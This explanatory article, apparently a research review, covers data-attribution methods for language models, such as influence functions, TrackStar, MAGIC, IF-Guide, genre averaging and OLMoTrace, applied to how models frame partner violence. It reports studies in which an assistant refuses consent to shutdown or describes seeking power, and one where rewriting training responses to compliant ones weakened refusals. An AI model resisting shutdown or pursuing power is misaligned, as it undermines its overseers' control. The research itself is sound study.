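| B | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 2) | 2 |

A looks twice as influential as B if we ignore the curvature, but B is four times as influential as A once we include it. Perhaps the first parameter affects punctuation in every document, so moving it would raise the loss across the whole corpus. Document A has a large gradient for that parameter but barely moves it. The second parameter might matter only in accounts of violence, so even B's smaller gradient moves it a long way. Real parameters rarely have such distinct roles, but curvature affects their influence scores in the same way.

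Real models also break the assumptions of the derivation. Developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, and many settings of the parameters fit a corpus equally well. The curvature can then be zero or negative in some directions, which makes the inverse of the curvature matrix useless. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) replaced this matrix with a related one whose curvature values are never negative, and added a small constant, called damping, to each value.

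With this change, the score approximates the result of taking the finished model and putting a little weight on one document, with a penalty for changing the model's other predictions or moving its parameters far. This is not quite the same as the result of training with another copy of the document in the corpus. Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against the first result and left open how well it approximates the second.

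The amount of damping can also change the ranking. They set it to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer. In the two-parameter example that would be 0.225, and B would still score higher, 1.38 to 0.47. With damping of 4, A would again score higher, 0.25 to 0.22.

### Making the calculation affordable

The curvature matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, so a model with a billion parameters has a matrix with a billion billion entries, far too many to store or invert. Grosse and colleagues approximated the matrix with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which George and colleagues published in 2018.

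EK-FAC first treats the layers of the network as independent, which splits one enormous matrix into a smaller one for each layer. It then assumes that the signals entering a layer are independent of the gradients at its output, so two small matrices, one for the inputs and one for the outputs, can approximate the layer's curvature. Finally, it finds the main directions of those small matrices and remeasures the curvature along each one, which corrects part of the error. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and a trillion curvature entries, but EK-FAC stores only about three million numbers.

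The drawback of EK-FAC is that it omits interactions between layers. Grosse and colleagues also computed influence using only the multilayer perceptron weights, which make up most of the network. They left out the attention parameters, which let a model relate one word to another.

Even when estimating curvature takes little compute, every candidate document still needs its own gradient, and computing gradients for a full corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues reused each gradient for dozens of queries and searched a sample of at least 10 million sequences in most of their experiments, so they probably missed some that were more influential.

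TrackStar covers the whole corpus by compressing the gradients. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of its training corpus. TrackStar rescales each gradient, projects it at random onto 65,536 dimensions, corrects it for curvature, and then scales it to a standard length so that long or unusual documents do not rank first for every query. The influence score is the similarity between the compressed gradients of the document and the query. The projection does not depend on the query, so the team could store the documents' gradients once and reuse them for thousands of queries.

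The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes, yet the projection had still lost detail that would have helped with the largest model. Because TrackStar scales gradients to equal length, it can rank documents but can't estimate how much a document would change a probability.

EK-FAC and TrackStar, as these teams used them, work from the finished model. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead differentiates through the entire training run. It starts from the query's gradient at the end of training and works backward one update at a time. At each update, it calculates how the weight of each document in the batch affected the final result through that update, then carries the gradient back to the previous one. Adding up each document's contributions gives the exact effect of a tiny change in its weight on the final result, for that run's starting point and document order. The method doesn't assume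 that training reached an optimum.

To test MAGIC's predictions, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained, and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. When they fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small language model, without 1 percent of the fine-tuning data, the predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.97. EK-FAC and another gradient method did no better than chance. Because the deletions were all random, the test does not show how well MAGIC would predict the effect of removing one kind of document.

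MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and it has to repeat the calculation for every query. It also needs smooth training, in which doubling a tiny change in a document's weight roughly doubles the effect, and many standard training procedures are not smooth. A simple remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the documents used in those steps get no score. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to reduce the compute by recovering the scores for many queries together.

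Another new approach avoids inverting the curvature matrix. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) sample parameter settings near the trained model and estimate influence from statistics of the losses at those settings.

### What the high-scoring documents have in common

Grosse and colleagues studied four pretrained models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. One of their queries was an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the top documents only shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the answer. For the largest, they were mostly science fiction in which an AI behaves like a living thing, and one top passage was about a man dying of thirst in a desert. For two other queries, in which the assistant described seeking resources and power, the top documents were almost all articles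 about the dangers of powerful AI.

In these cases, the scores picked out recognizable kinds of document, more through shared themes than shared wording. Stories of jealousy might likewise influence a romantic account of Mark's grip, even if they contain neither a grip nor a broken wrist. The models that gave the answers were larger and had further training, so the results show which documents helped make such answers possible, but not why the assistant chose them.

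Anthropic, where Grosse and colleagues did this work, reports in *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) that English passages also influenced Korean and Turkish translations of the shutdown query, and much more strongly in larger models. If the same holds for partner violence, counting only the Korean documents in a corpus would miss some of what shaped a Korean answer.

No single sequence dominated the influence scores on the 22-billion-parameter model, although the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Even when the query was a famous quotation, the influence was spread over many sequences, and the top 100 all contained nearly the same passage. This spread is a good reason to add up the scores over groups of documents.

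The scores were also sensitive to word order. Passages that mention the "first President of the United States" before George Washington influenced a query with the same order, but passages with the reverse order had almost no influence. A document that explains Mark's jealousy before describing the injury could therefore score very differently from one that begins with the injury. Grosse and colleagues caution that this may be a limit of influence functions, and that a model could still generalize across word orders over full training.

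In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining documents for models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, using 40 factual and 40 simple mathematical questions for each model. The answer to a factual question appeared among the top 500 documents for 55 percent of queries with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger. The answer to a mathematical question almost never did.

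The documents that influenced answers to mathematics questions often showed how to do the calculation, in formulas or code. A document that influenced the answer to one question about the slope of a line tended to influence answers to other slope questions, even when the numbers differed. Each document also contributed less than it did for factual questions, relative to the amount of information in the answer.

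Explaining violence by the offender's feelings may be more like a procedure than a fact. A writer can apply it to a new couple and a new injury, and the model could have learned it from thousands of documents that each contributed a little. This is only an analogy, because Ruis and colleagues studied arithmetic, slopes and linear equations. But it suggests that a search for the sentence "Mark lost control" would miss much of the text the model learned from to write it.

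TrackStar's results on facts support that suspicion. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues compared it with BM25, a standard keyword search, which was much better at finding passages that stated a fact. But when they trained the model for one more step on a retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer about two and a half times as much as BM25's. Many of TrackStar's passages only mentioned a related name or made a certain type of answer seem more likely.

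### Asking about the framing instead of the topic

If the query were only a romantic sentence about Mark and Anna, wedding columns, relationship advice and any other documents that make sentences about couples more probable would score high. Most of them would also make a plain account more probable.

The remedy is to make the query a contrast. Let *c* be the prompt, *r* a romanticizing continuation and *s* a plain one, and trace the difference

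$$f(\theta)=\log p(r\mid c,\theta)-\log p(s\mid c,\theta)$$

The influence formula is linear in the query gradient, so a document's contrast score is its score for *r* minus its score for *s*. In the two-parameter example, the romantic continuation has the gradient (1, 1) and the plain one has (1, −1). Both become more probable as the first parameter rises, so that parameter represents their shared topic. Document A scores 0.5 for both continuations, so its contrast score is 0. Document B scores 2 for the romantic continuation and −2 for the plain one, so its contrast score is 4.

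How well the cancellation works depends on how closely the continuations match. If *r* sounds like a novel and *s* like a police report, documents written in the style of a novel may get the highest scores, including novels that condemn Mark. A better pair would be "Mark grabbed her wrist because he could not bear to lose her" and "Mark grabbed her wrist because he meant to stop her leaving". Researchers would need many such pairs. If they average log-probabilities per token, the contrast is the preference score, and each document's influence score estimates how that document affects the preference.

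A document can get a high contrast score by making the romantic continuation more probable or by making the plain one less probable. Reporting each continuation's score separately would show which. It would also reveal documents that raise both equally, which the contrast hides even if they are the reason the model mentions the violence at all.

### Why removing toxic documents barely worked

The most detailed attempt to use this kind of contrast is *IF-GUIDE*, a study of toxic language. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) began with the standard method. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text and collected toxic continuations from a public test set, using an automatic classifier to label them. They averaged the gradients of these continuations into one query, scored every training document, removed the top-scoring ones and retrained the model from scratch.

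The results were poor. Removing up to 10 percent of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10 percent. Removing half the data lowered toxicity by 33 percent but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

Coalson and colleagues give two reasons. First, high-scoring documents often contained common, harmless tokens, such as punctuation or "the", which help to predict nearly any sentence, including toxic ones. Second, a single score for a whole document doesn't show which part is harmful. One abusive paragraph in a long page can be missed among thousands of harmless tokens, and removing the page discards those tokens too.

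Their method, IF-Guide, deals with the first problem by subtracting the average gradient of non-toxic continuations from that of toxic ones. It deals with the second by scoring individual tokens, which is possible because a document's loss is a sum over its tokens, so its influence score can be split the same way. IF-Guide marks the tokens with the top 1 percent of scores as suspicious and ranks documents by how many of these tokens they contain and how high their scores are. It then goes down the ranking and selects the suspicious tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2 percent of all tokens.

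IF-Guide doesn't delete the selected tokens. During training it rewards the model for predicting all the other tokens, as usual, but penalizes it for giving the selected ones a high probability:

$$-\sum_{j\notin T}\log p(x_j\mid x_{<j})+\lambda\sum_{j\in T}\log p(x_j\mid x_{<j})$$

Here $T$ is the set of selected tokens in a document, $x_{<j}$ is the text before token $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

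The team then generated 25 short continuations for each test prompt. With an ordinary one-billion-parameter model, at least one continuation was toxic for 59.1 percent of prompts. IF-Guide reduced this to 6.5 percent. Using the classifier to replace toxic training documents with clean text reduced it only to 35.7 percent. Across four models, IF-Guide cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4, and the average toxicity of each prompt's worst continuation by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5.

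The same classifier selected the toxic queries and graded the results, which could make the method look more effective than it is. With a different classifier, designed to detect implicit toxicity such as stereotyping, the score for the worst continuation still fell by more than half, from 0.548 to 0.245. But the models became less fluent. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 18.7 to 22.2 for the same one-billion-parameter model. Applying IF-Guide to models that had already finished pretraining avoided nearly all of this loss of fluency and still reduced toxicity several-fold.

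These large reductions do not show that the improved scores found the causes of toxicity, because IF-Guide changed both the scoring and the training objective, and penalizing text is a much stronger intervention than deleting it. Toxicity is also easier to target than framing, because insults and obscenities mark much of it, while a sentence like "Nobody had ever needed her like this" contains no word that a toxicity classifier would flag.

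Scoring tokens could still help us study framing. A novel may have two sentences that excuse Mark and three hundred pages about other things, so we would learn little about those sentences from a single score for the book. Grosse and colleagues warn against reading too much into any one token's score, though, because the token's gradient also reflects the text before and after it.

### Does the curvature help?

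Curvature reversed the ranking in the two-parameter example, but the evidence from real models is mixed. Grosse and colleagues found that plain gradient products matched their benchmark less well than EK-FAC did, and often returned passages with no visible connection to the query. Ruis and colleagues found EK-FAC significantly better than a method without curvature. In TrackStar's tests on Wikipedia sentences, scaling the gradients to equal length raised the measured influence of the retrieved sentences from 0.35 to 0.65, and adding a curvature correction raised it to 0.85.

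Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) reported a result less favourable to influence functions in *Concept Influence*. Simpler approximations matched or beat standard influence functions and were more than 20 times faster. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on four datasets that included bad medical advice and insecure code, then filtered the data with each method. In many settings, filtering with the approximations worked as well as filtering with influence functions. For a study of framing, it would be sensible to run a faster method alongside EK-FAC and see whether EK-FAC's scores predict anything better.

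### When the model reads a document

A document's influence depends on when it appears in training, which a score computed from the finished model may not reflect. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues noticed that TrackStar did worse at finding the source of some very common facts. When they asked where the Munich Symphony Orchestra came from, the top passage was about an orchestra in Amsterdam. They suggest that the model learned early that Munich is in Germany, so the relevant documents produced only weak gradients by the end of training.

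The same could happen to common ways of framing harm. If a model learned from thousands of news stories in the first weeks of pretraining that jealous men "snap", those stories might score low at the end of training and rank below a few documents that use the word in an unusual setting. Scoring the documents at several points during training would help detect this. MAGIC takes the order of the training data into account, but only for the one run it replays.

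Ruis and colleagues used a fine-tuned model for the answers and the query gradients, and the base model for the document gradients and the curvature. Their scores therefore leave out the fine-tuning data. An assistant that calls Mark's violence a "dispute" might have learned to do so during pretraining or fine-tuning, but a search restricted to pretraining data would return a pretraining document either way.

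### From a small change in weight to removing a genre

An influence score describes the effect of a very small change to the training data. The usual way to predict the effect of removing a thousand novels is to add up their scores, which assumes that each novel's contribution stays the same when the others are removed. MAGIC calculates the effect of the small change exactly, but its predictions still get worse as the share of removed data rises from 1 to 20 percent.

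A genre is a harder case than a random 20 percent, because other genres may teach the same habit. Suppose that either novels or podcasts alone could teach a model that jealous men "snap". Giving slightly less weight to either one then changes almost nothing, so both get scores near zero, even though removing both would remove the habit.

In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee tested removing examples from fine-tuning data. They trained the midtrained version of OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 conversations and chose seven behaviours to study, including presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid and refusing harmful requests. They scored every conversation with EK-FAC and several other methods, removed the highest-scoring 10 or 25 percent and trained again.

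Removing the top-scoring conversations reduced most behaviours no more than removing conversations at random, with refusal the one clear exception. Only about 0.2 percent of the conversations combined "valid" with words such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing the top-scoring 10 percent did not make the model validate feelings any less. Training the model only on coding problems still produced every behaviour except refusal, though some were weaker.

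Rosser and Lee think that the model had already learned most of these behaviours during midtraining, as parts of an assistant's character, and that almost any fine-tuning brings them out together. If so, the scores were applied to data from the wrong stage of training. Filtering was somewhat more effective when they started from a version of the model without midtraining, which fits that explanation. They used a small sample and a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, so the result may not carry over to full-scale training.

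Rosser and Lee ran a second, stricter test of EK-FAC, in which they knew the source of the problem. They trained a model on 6,000 harmless conversations mixed with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. The model gave misaligned answers 18.7 percent of the time. Removing 6,000 random examples reduced this to 13.9 percent, and removing the 6,000 that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced it to 12.2 percent. Removing examples based on the judgments of a language model that read each one reduced it to zero.

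Influence scores can be informative even when removing the examples they identify has little effect. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) studied how four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters learn to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to select 2.5 percent of each model's fine-tuning data. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Keeping the questions but rewriting the responses strengthened or weakened the behaviour as intended, with larger and longer-lasting effects than rewriting random examples.

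The timing of the effects varied here too. Rewriting examples scored as helpful to the behaviour often produced a large early change that faded. Rewriting those scored as harmful to it tended to have an effect that grew later in training, though not in every model.

Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in refusals of harmful requests. The 7-billion-parameter model originally scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a test of such refusals. Deleting the examples ranked as most helpful to refusal lowered the score to 0.825, and replacing their responses with compliant ones lowered it to 0.416. Making the same replacement in random examples lowered it to 0.631. On another test, rewriting random examples did almost as much damage as rewriting the selected ones, so the advantage of choosing by influence varied between tests. Rewriting responses to favour refusal also made the model refuse more harmless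 requests.

The experiment separates two uses of an influence score. A high score may identify a document whose rewording would have a large effect on the model, even if the original wording did little to create the behaviour. High scores could therefore help someone change how a model describes abuse, but they are much weaker evidence about whether romance novels taught the model to excuse Mark.

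Rewriting doesn't always work, either. Rosser and Lee removed the bold formatting from their fine-tuning data, and the model still used bold in as many answers as before. Luo and colleagues also had an easier task than a study of framing would, because the opposite of answering a question is easy to write. A scene in which Anna mistakes Mark's violence for need has no single opposite, and a clumsy rewrite might remove the violence along with the excuse for it.

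## Adding up influence by genre

Influence scores are too noisy for us to learn much about a document from its score alone, but we could still learn something about a genre by averaging the scores of thousands of documents. If the errors in the individual scores are independent, averaging 10,000 scores makes the error a hundred times smaller. Averaging doesn't reduce any error that all the documents share.

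In June 2026, Matlin and colleagues applied this idea to 5.68 million documents from OLMo 3's pretraining corpus. They wanted to know which kinds of text support social reasoning and which support scientific reasoning, so their findings are only indirectly relevant to framing. But the method would also work with other queries, including ones about harm.

### From documents to bins

The team ran the topic and format classifiers from Wettig and colleagues on the web pages and PDFs, which make up 87 percent of the corpus's distinct documents. They left out code, mathematics, research papers and Wikipedia. The 24 topics and 24 formats give 576 possible pairs of labels, and documents with the same pair form a bin, such as Social Life × Q&A Forum.

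The largest bin holds over 100,000 times as many documents as the smallest, so a random sample of the corpus would contain very few documents from the small bins. The team instead took 10,000 documents from each bin, or every document in the 17 bins that had fewer.

They then used TrackStar to score each document against the questions and correct answers of four multiple-choice tests. SocialIQA has questions about everyday situations, such as how someone will feel afterwards. ARC-Challenge has science questions that take some reasoning. The other two are the social science and STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) parts of MMLU, a large set of exam questions that mostly test knowledge.

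For a test *b* and a bin *k*, the average influence is

$$\bar{s}_{b,k}=\frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{d\in D_k}\frac{1}{|Q_b|}\sum_{q\in Q_b}s(d,q)$$

Here $D_k$ is the set of sampled documents in the bin, $Q_b$ is the set of questions in the test, and $s(d,q)$ is the influence score of document *d* on question *q*. The inner sum averages one document's scores over all the questions, and the outer sum averages over the documents.

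To compare the tests, the team converted these averages to z-scores:

$$z_{b,k}=\frac{\bar{s}_{b,k}-\mu_b}{\sigma_b}$$

where $\mu_b$ is the mean of the 576 bin averages for that test and $\sigma_b$ is their standard deviation. A z-score of +2 means that a bin's average is two standard deviations above the mean for all bins.

A z-score compares a bin with the other bins, so a bin can have a negative z-score even if its documents make the correct answers more probable. Suppose the 576 averages have a mean of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.005. A bin that averages 0.02 gets a z-score of +3, and one that averages 0.002 gets −0.6, although its positive average means that its documents make the correct answers slightly more probable. Matlin and colleagues call positive bins supportive and negative ones suppressive, which is a stronger interpretation than the z-scores alone justify.

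### Literature, but not fiction

Documentation, which covers technical writing and source code, was the top format on three of the four tests, with average z-scores between +1.97 and +2.40. On the fourth, SocialIQA, it averaged only +0.44, behind Customer Support at +1.07. The topics Literature and Social Life had positive averages on SocialIQA and negative ones on the other three tests. News articles were among the three lowest formats on all four.

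The labels do not support the conclusion that the model learned about people from novels. The topic Literature is meant for literary criticism, linguistics and philosophy, but the classifiers evidently put a lot of fiction there too, since Literature × Creative Writing is the third-largest bin in the corpus by tokens. Still, if fiction in general were what helped, Creative Writing, the format for fiction, should also have stood out on SocialIQA, and it was close to neutral. A few bins of stories did score well, such as Home & Hobbies × Creative Writing, which came 14th of 576.

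The top bin for SocialIQA was Literature × Customer Support, with a z-score of +16.0. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), the web page for the same study, lists the bin's other scores as −7.31 for MMLU social sciences, −5.75 for MMLU STEM and −1.92 for ARC-Challenge. The Customer Support label is meant for pages such as troubleshooting guides, but the paper describes the contents of this bin as short questions and answers from book clubs. The documents average 245 words and use second-person pronouns such as "you" nearly three times as often as the sample as a whole.

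The bin holds only about 34,000 of the 1.1 billion labelled documents. Even a tiny misclassification rate would fill a bin that small, so its name doesn't reliably indicate what it contains.

The book-club bin's score of 16 also has a large effect on the summary figures. The squares of SocialIQA's 576 z-scores add up to 576, and 16² is 256, so this bin accounts for 44 percent of the variation in those scores. Averaged over the 24 formats, Literature's z-score is 1.09 higher on SocialIQA than on the other tests, and the book-club bin contributes about 0.87 of that 1.09.

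The correlations between tests also need care. Across the 576 bins, SocialIQA's scores correlate at 0.06, 0.09 and 0.22 with those of the other three tests. The correlations among those three range from 0.76 to 0.86 according to the paper's main text and the web page, but from 0.53 to 0.86 according to two of the paper's figure captions. Only the wider range fits the paper's other statistics. Matlin and colleagues report that the average correlation among the three is 0.52 higher than SocialIQA's average correlation with them. SocialIQA's average is 0.12, so the average among the three must be about 0.64, which is impossible if each correlation is at least 0.76.

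Excluding the book-club bin raises SocialIQA's correlations to between 0.35 and 0.37. SocialIQA still looks different from the other tests, but the gap is much narrower than in the published comparison.

Half of SocialIQA's top 20 bins are conversational or personal, such as relationship questions on forums, and half are manuals, legal notices, tables and the like. Industrial × Documentation ranked second on SocialIQA and first on the other three tests. A model is unlikely to learn about people's feelings from industrial manuals, so some of the influence may come from features that all four tests share, such as their multiple-choice format.

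### The moral-reasoning tests

In an appendix, Matlin and colleagues applied the method to further tests, some about moral judgement. They first checked whether the model did better than guessing, since one can learn little from attribution about an ability the model lacks.

The model answered 53.3 percent of MMLU's moral and humanities questions correctly, where guessing would give 25 percent. On ETHICS, a set of moral judgements, it scored 56.6 percent against 50 percent for guessing, after the team excluded the justice questions, on which it did worse than guessing. On MORABLES, a test based on fables, it scored 26.0 percent against 20 percent for guessing. It scored 63.5 percent against 50 percent on a test about exceptions to moral rules, which has only 148 questions.

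The highest-scoring bins reveal little about where moral judgement comes from. Literature × Customer Support was the top bin for MMLU's moral questions, but also for the justice questions, which the model failed. For the fables, the top bin was Politics × Legal Notices. Politics × Documentation had a positive score on all twelve social and moral tests that the team compared, with an average z-score of +3.47. Its average on the control tests was +3.57, so its influence was not specific to social or moral questions.

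The test about exceptions to rules had the most narrative bins in its top 20, with three of creative writing and two of news articles. It has only 148 questions, so this could easily be noise. Models also give only a verdict in all of these tests, so the results could not show where a model's account of Mark's motive came from.

### Unlearning as a causal check

A high average means that a bin's gradients tend to point in the same direction as a test's gradients. To find out whether the model depended on such documents, the team made it forget some of them and measured how much its accuracy fell.

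Each step of their unlearning method combines the gradient of the loss on documents to keep with the gradient of the loss on documents to forget:

$$g=\frac{g_{\text{keep}}}{\lVert g_{\text{keep}}\rVert}-\frac{g_{\text{forget}}}{\lVert g_{\text{forget}}\rVert}$$

Moving the parameters against *g* improves predictions on the documents to keep and worsens them on the documents to forget. Dividing each gradient by its length keeps either one from dominating. Training normally stops when the model predicts the documents to forget as badly as the original model predicted shuffled versions of them.

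For each topic and test, the team made the model forget the 200 documents with the most influence on that test and, in a separate run, 200 random documents from the same topic. With 24 topics and three random seeds, this gave 72 pairs of runs per test. The table shows how much more accuracy the model typically lost from forgetting the influential documents than from forgetting the random ones.

| Test | Median extra loss (percentage points) | 95 percent interval |
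|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The result is clear for SocialIQA, where the original model scored 80.3 percent. For MMLU STEM, one statistical test found an effect and another did not. MMLU social sciences showed no clear effect, and on ARC-Challenge the random documents did slightly more damage.

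The two sets of documents in each pair came from the same topic, so this experiment tests only whether the scores pick out important documents within a topic. Answering the question about genre would require testing whether one topic matters more than another.

The team came closer to answering that question by making the model forget 2,000 documents from one topic at a time. Forgetting Education & Jobs did the most damage on average, including a loss of 2.7 points on SocialIQA. But forgetting documents from across the corpus lowered the SocialIQA score about as much as forgetting many of the single topics did, so the effect of a topic is hard to separate from the general harm of unlearning. The team did not unlearn individual bins, so they did not test the book-club bin's effect causally.

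They also checked whether restricting the forgotten documents to one topic made the damage more specific to the intended test. In the strictest version, they compared forgetting documents from the highest-scoring bin's topic with forgetting the most influential documents from anywhere in the corpus. Restricting the topic made the damage less specific on all three tests with a measurable effect. When they piloted three candidate topics and kept the best, the restriction made the damage more specific for SocialIQA but not for MMLU social sciences.

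A later experiment gave the clearest evidence that a topic matters, but its results disagreed with the influence scores. It used parts of ToMBench, a test of understanding other people's thoughts, that cover hints, social blunders and non-literal remarks. Making the model forget documents on Social Life reduced accuracy by 12.3 points on the main measure, after subtracting the loss in a control run. Making it forget documents on science and technology had almost no effect. Yet Social Life ranked only in the middle for influence, and across the 24 topics, the rank correlation between influence and lost accuracy was about zero.

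Someone using influence to choose which topics to test would probably have missed the one that mattered most. The experiment is small, with three kinds of question and three seeds, and the original model was already near the limit on several parts of the test. Still, a study of framing should test unlearning on some bins with average scores as well as the top ones.

### Why an average is not a total

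Taking 10,000 documents from every bin shows what a typical document in each bin contributes. What a whole genre contributes also depends on how much of it the corpus contains. If bin *k* has $N_k$ documents in the full corpus, its estimated total influence is

$$T_{b,k}=N_k\,\bar{s}_{b,k}$$

In the earlier example, one bin averaged 0.02 and had a z-score of +3, while the other averaged 0.002 and had a z-score of −0.6. Suppose the first bin has 20,000 documents and the second has one million. Their totals are 400 and 2,000, so the bin with the negative z-score contributes five times as much.

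Real bins differ even more in size. OLMo 3's corpus has 10.71 million documents in Literature × Creative Writing, about 315 times as many as in Literature × Customer Support. The creative writing bin could therefore match the smaller bin's total influence with about 1/315 of the influence per document. When Matlin and colleagues weighted the bins by token count, the largest positive contributions to SocialIQA came from big technical and tutorial bins.

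Wettig and colleagues published the composition of a cleaned 200-billion-token web corpus, which gives an idea of how common the relevant formats are.

| Format | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% |
| News articles | 9.0% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% |
| Creative writing | at most 2.7% |

If a story and a forum thread of the same length had equal influence on how a model describes abuse, forums would have at least three times fiction's total influence. Fiction could still have more influence, because these shares include text unrelated to abuse, such as gardening blogs and football threads. A count of the passages in each genre that describe violence between partners would be more informative, but nobody seems to have published one.

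The shares also change when developers filter the web for quality. Comment sections make up 4.4 percent of the text that passes FineWeb-Edu, a filter that favours educational pages, and 12.4 percent of the text that passes DCLM-fasttext, which favours text resembling conversations with GPT-4. The topic Social Life makes up 1.3 percent of the first corpus and 4.4 percent of the second. A genre could therefore have the same average influence in both corpora but a total influence several times larger in one.

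OLMo 3's developers repeated documents they considered high quality, so the training mix contains about 3.87 billion documents, of which 1.26 billion are distinct. Matlin and colleagues removed the duplicates before sampling, but a genre's total influence should include them because the model trained on them.

Even a total that includes the copies does not predict what would happen if a genre were missing, because a model may learn the same habit from other genres. Training models with genres left out tests this directly.

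### Running the pipeline on framing

To study the framing of harm, a researcher would replace the exam questions with several hundred contrast queries, like the two accounts of Mark's grip that differ only in his motive. They would have to subtract one account's gradient from the other's before TrackStar scales the result to a standard length, because otherwise the parts that represent the shared topic might not cancel out. Separate sets of pairs for romanticizing, minimizing and dramatizing would give three scores for each of the 576 bins.

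They would also need a control, as ARC-Challenge was for SocialIQA. This could be a set of pairs with a similar difference in style but no harm, such as a romantic and a plain account of a walk by the sea. If Creative Writing scored high on both the walk and the violence, the model had probably learned from it to write romantically in general.

The team also compared each bin's influence on the questions that the model answered correctly with its influence on those it got wrong. For SocialIQA, the book-club bin had a z-score of +17.6 on the correct answers and +4.5 on the wrong ones. This analysis would carry over well to framing. A researcher could collect summaries that the model wrote itself and compare each bin's influence on those that excuse Mark with its influence on those that do not.

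For the unlearning check, researchers would measure the preference score and code the model's freely written summaries, instead of counting correct answers. They would also have to check that the model still wrote normally, since a damaged model might stop romanticizing abuse only because it could no longer write a coherent scene.

The most serious weakness is that the labels do not separate romance from true crime, so averaging could hide the effect the researcher is looking for. If half the stories in a bin score +0.02 on the romanticizing pairs and half score −0.02, the bin's average is zero, the same as for a bin of recipes. Creative Writing's neutral score on SocialIQA might hide such a split.

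Wettig and colleagues suggest that others could subdivide their categories by the same procedure, in which a large model labels a sample of pages and a small classifier is trained to copy its labels. For fiction, the new labels could include romance, crime and horror, and perhaps whether the text endorses the harm it depicts. Errors would probably increase, because romance is harder to tell from literary fiction than a recipe is from a product page. On pages where the large model was confident, the existing format classifier matched its labels 91.8 percent of the time on average, but only 80.5 percent in the worst category.

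OLMo 3's corpus has no separate collection of books, so it includes a published novel only if the novel appears on a web page or in a PDF. A developer who trains on a book collection would have to label it separately, because the classifiers are designed for web pages and can process at most 8,192 tokens, which covers only the opening chapters of a novel.

The scoring may miss even more of a long story. Documents in Literature × Creative Writing average about 4,400 tokens, and the published settings suggest that the pipeline cut documents off at 1,024 tokens when computing gradients. If so, the scores for a story of average length reflect only about its first quarter and could miss a later reckoning with the violence.

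The original study used about 37,000 GPU-hours on H200 data-centre chips. Computing the document gradients took 20,000 GPU-hours, labelling the corpus took 8,000, and the unlearning experiments took 6,000. The gradients for the test questions took only 20 GPU-hours, so a team with the stored document gradients, about 44 gigabytes of data, could add framing queries with very little computation. But Matlin and colleagues do not list those gradients among their planned releases, and they are deliberately withholding the scores of individual documents. An outside team would have to compute the document gradients again, and it would need a new sample anyway if it wanted enough romance novels to measure.

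## Tracing by matching text and by looking inside the model

Scoring a corpus with gradients takes thousands of GPU-hours. Searching the corpus for the words a model wrote takes less compute, as does recording which parts of the model become active as it processes a document. Either method can find a genre that is a plausible source for "Mark lost control", but neither measures how the documents changed the model during training.

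### Searching for the same words

OLMoTrace is a search tool for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. It shows which training documents contain parts of a model's answer word for word. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes an index of 4.6 trillion tokens that covers all of one model's training data, from pretraining to post-training.

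The index is a suffix array, which lists every token position in the corpus, sorted in dictionary order by the text that runs from that position to the end. Positions where the text begins with the same words are therefore next to each other. To trace the answer "Mark lost control when she tried to leave", the program finds where that sentence would go in the list. If the corpus doesn't contain the whole sentence, the text at one of the two neighbouring positions has the longest match with the beginning of the answer, perhaps "Mark lost control when". The program repeats the search starting from "lost", then from "control" and so on, and drops every match that lies inside a longer one.

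A match must consist of whole words and can't continue past the end of a sentence. Most answers still contain many matches, so the program keeps only the most distinctive, about one for every twenty tokens of the answer. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each span and keeps the spans with the lowest products:

$$P(\text{span})=\prod_i p(w_i)$$

The filter is poorly suited to tracing framing because it favors long spans and rare words, both of which lower the product of the word frequencies. Suppose "lost" and "control" each make up one word in 5,000, "fractured" one in a million and "wrist" one in 100,000. The product is 4 × 10⁻⁸ for "lost control" and 10⁻¹¹ for "fractured wrist", so the program is more likely to keep "fractured wrist", which describes the injury, than "lost control", which excuses it.

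For each remaining span, the program retrieves up to ten documents, picking at random if there are more. It then ranks the documents by how well they match the prompt and the whole answer, using BM25, the keyword search method that TrackStar was also compared with. The search takes about four and a half seconds for an answer of average length.

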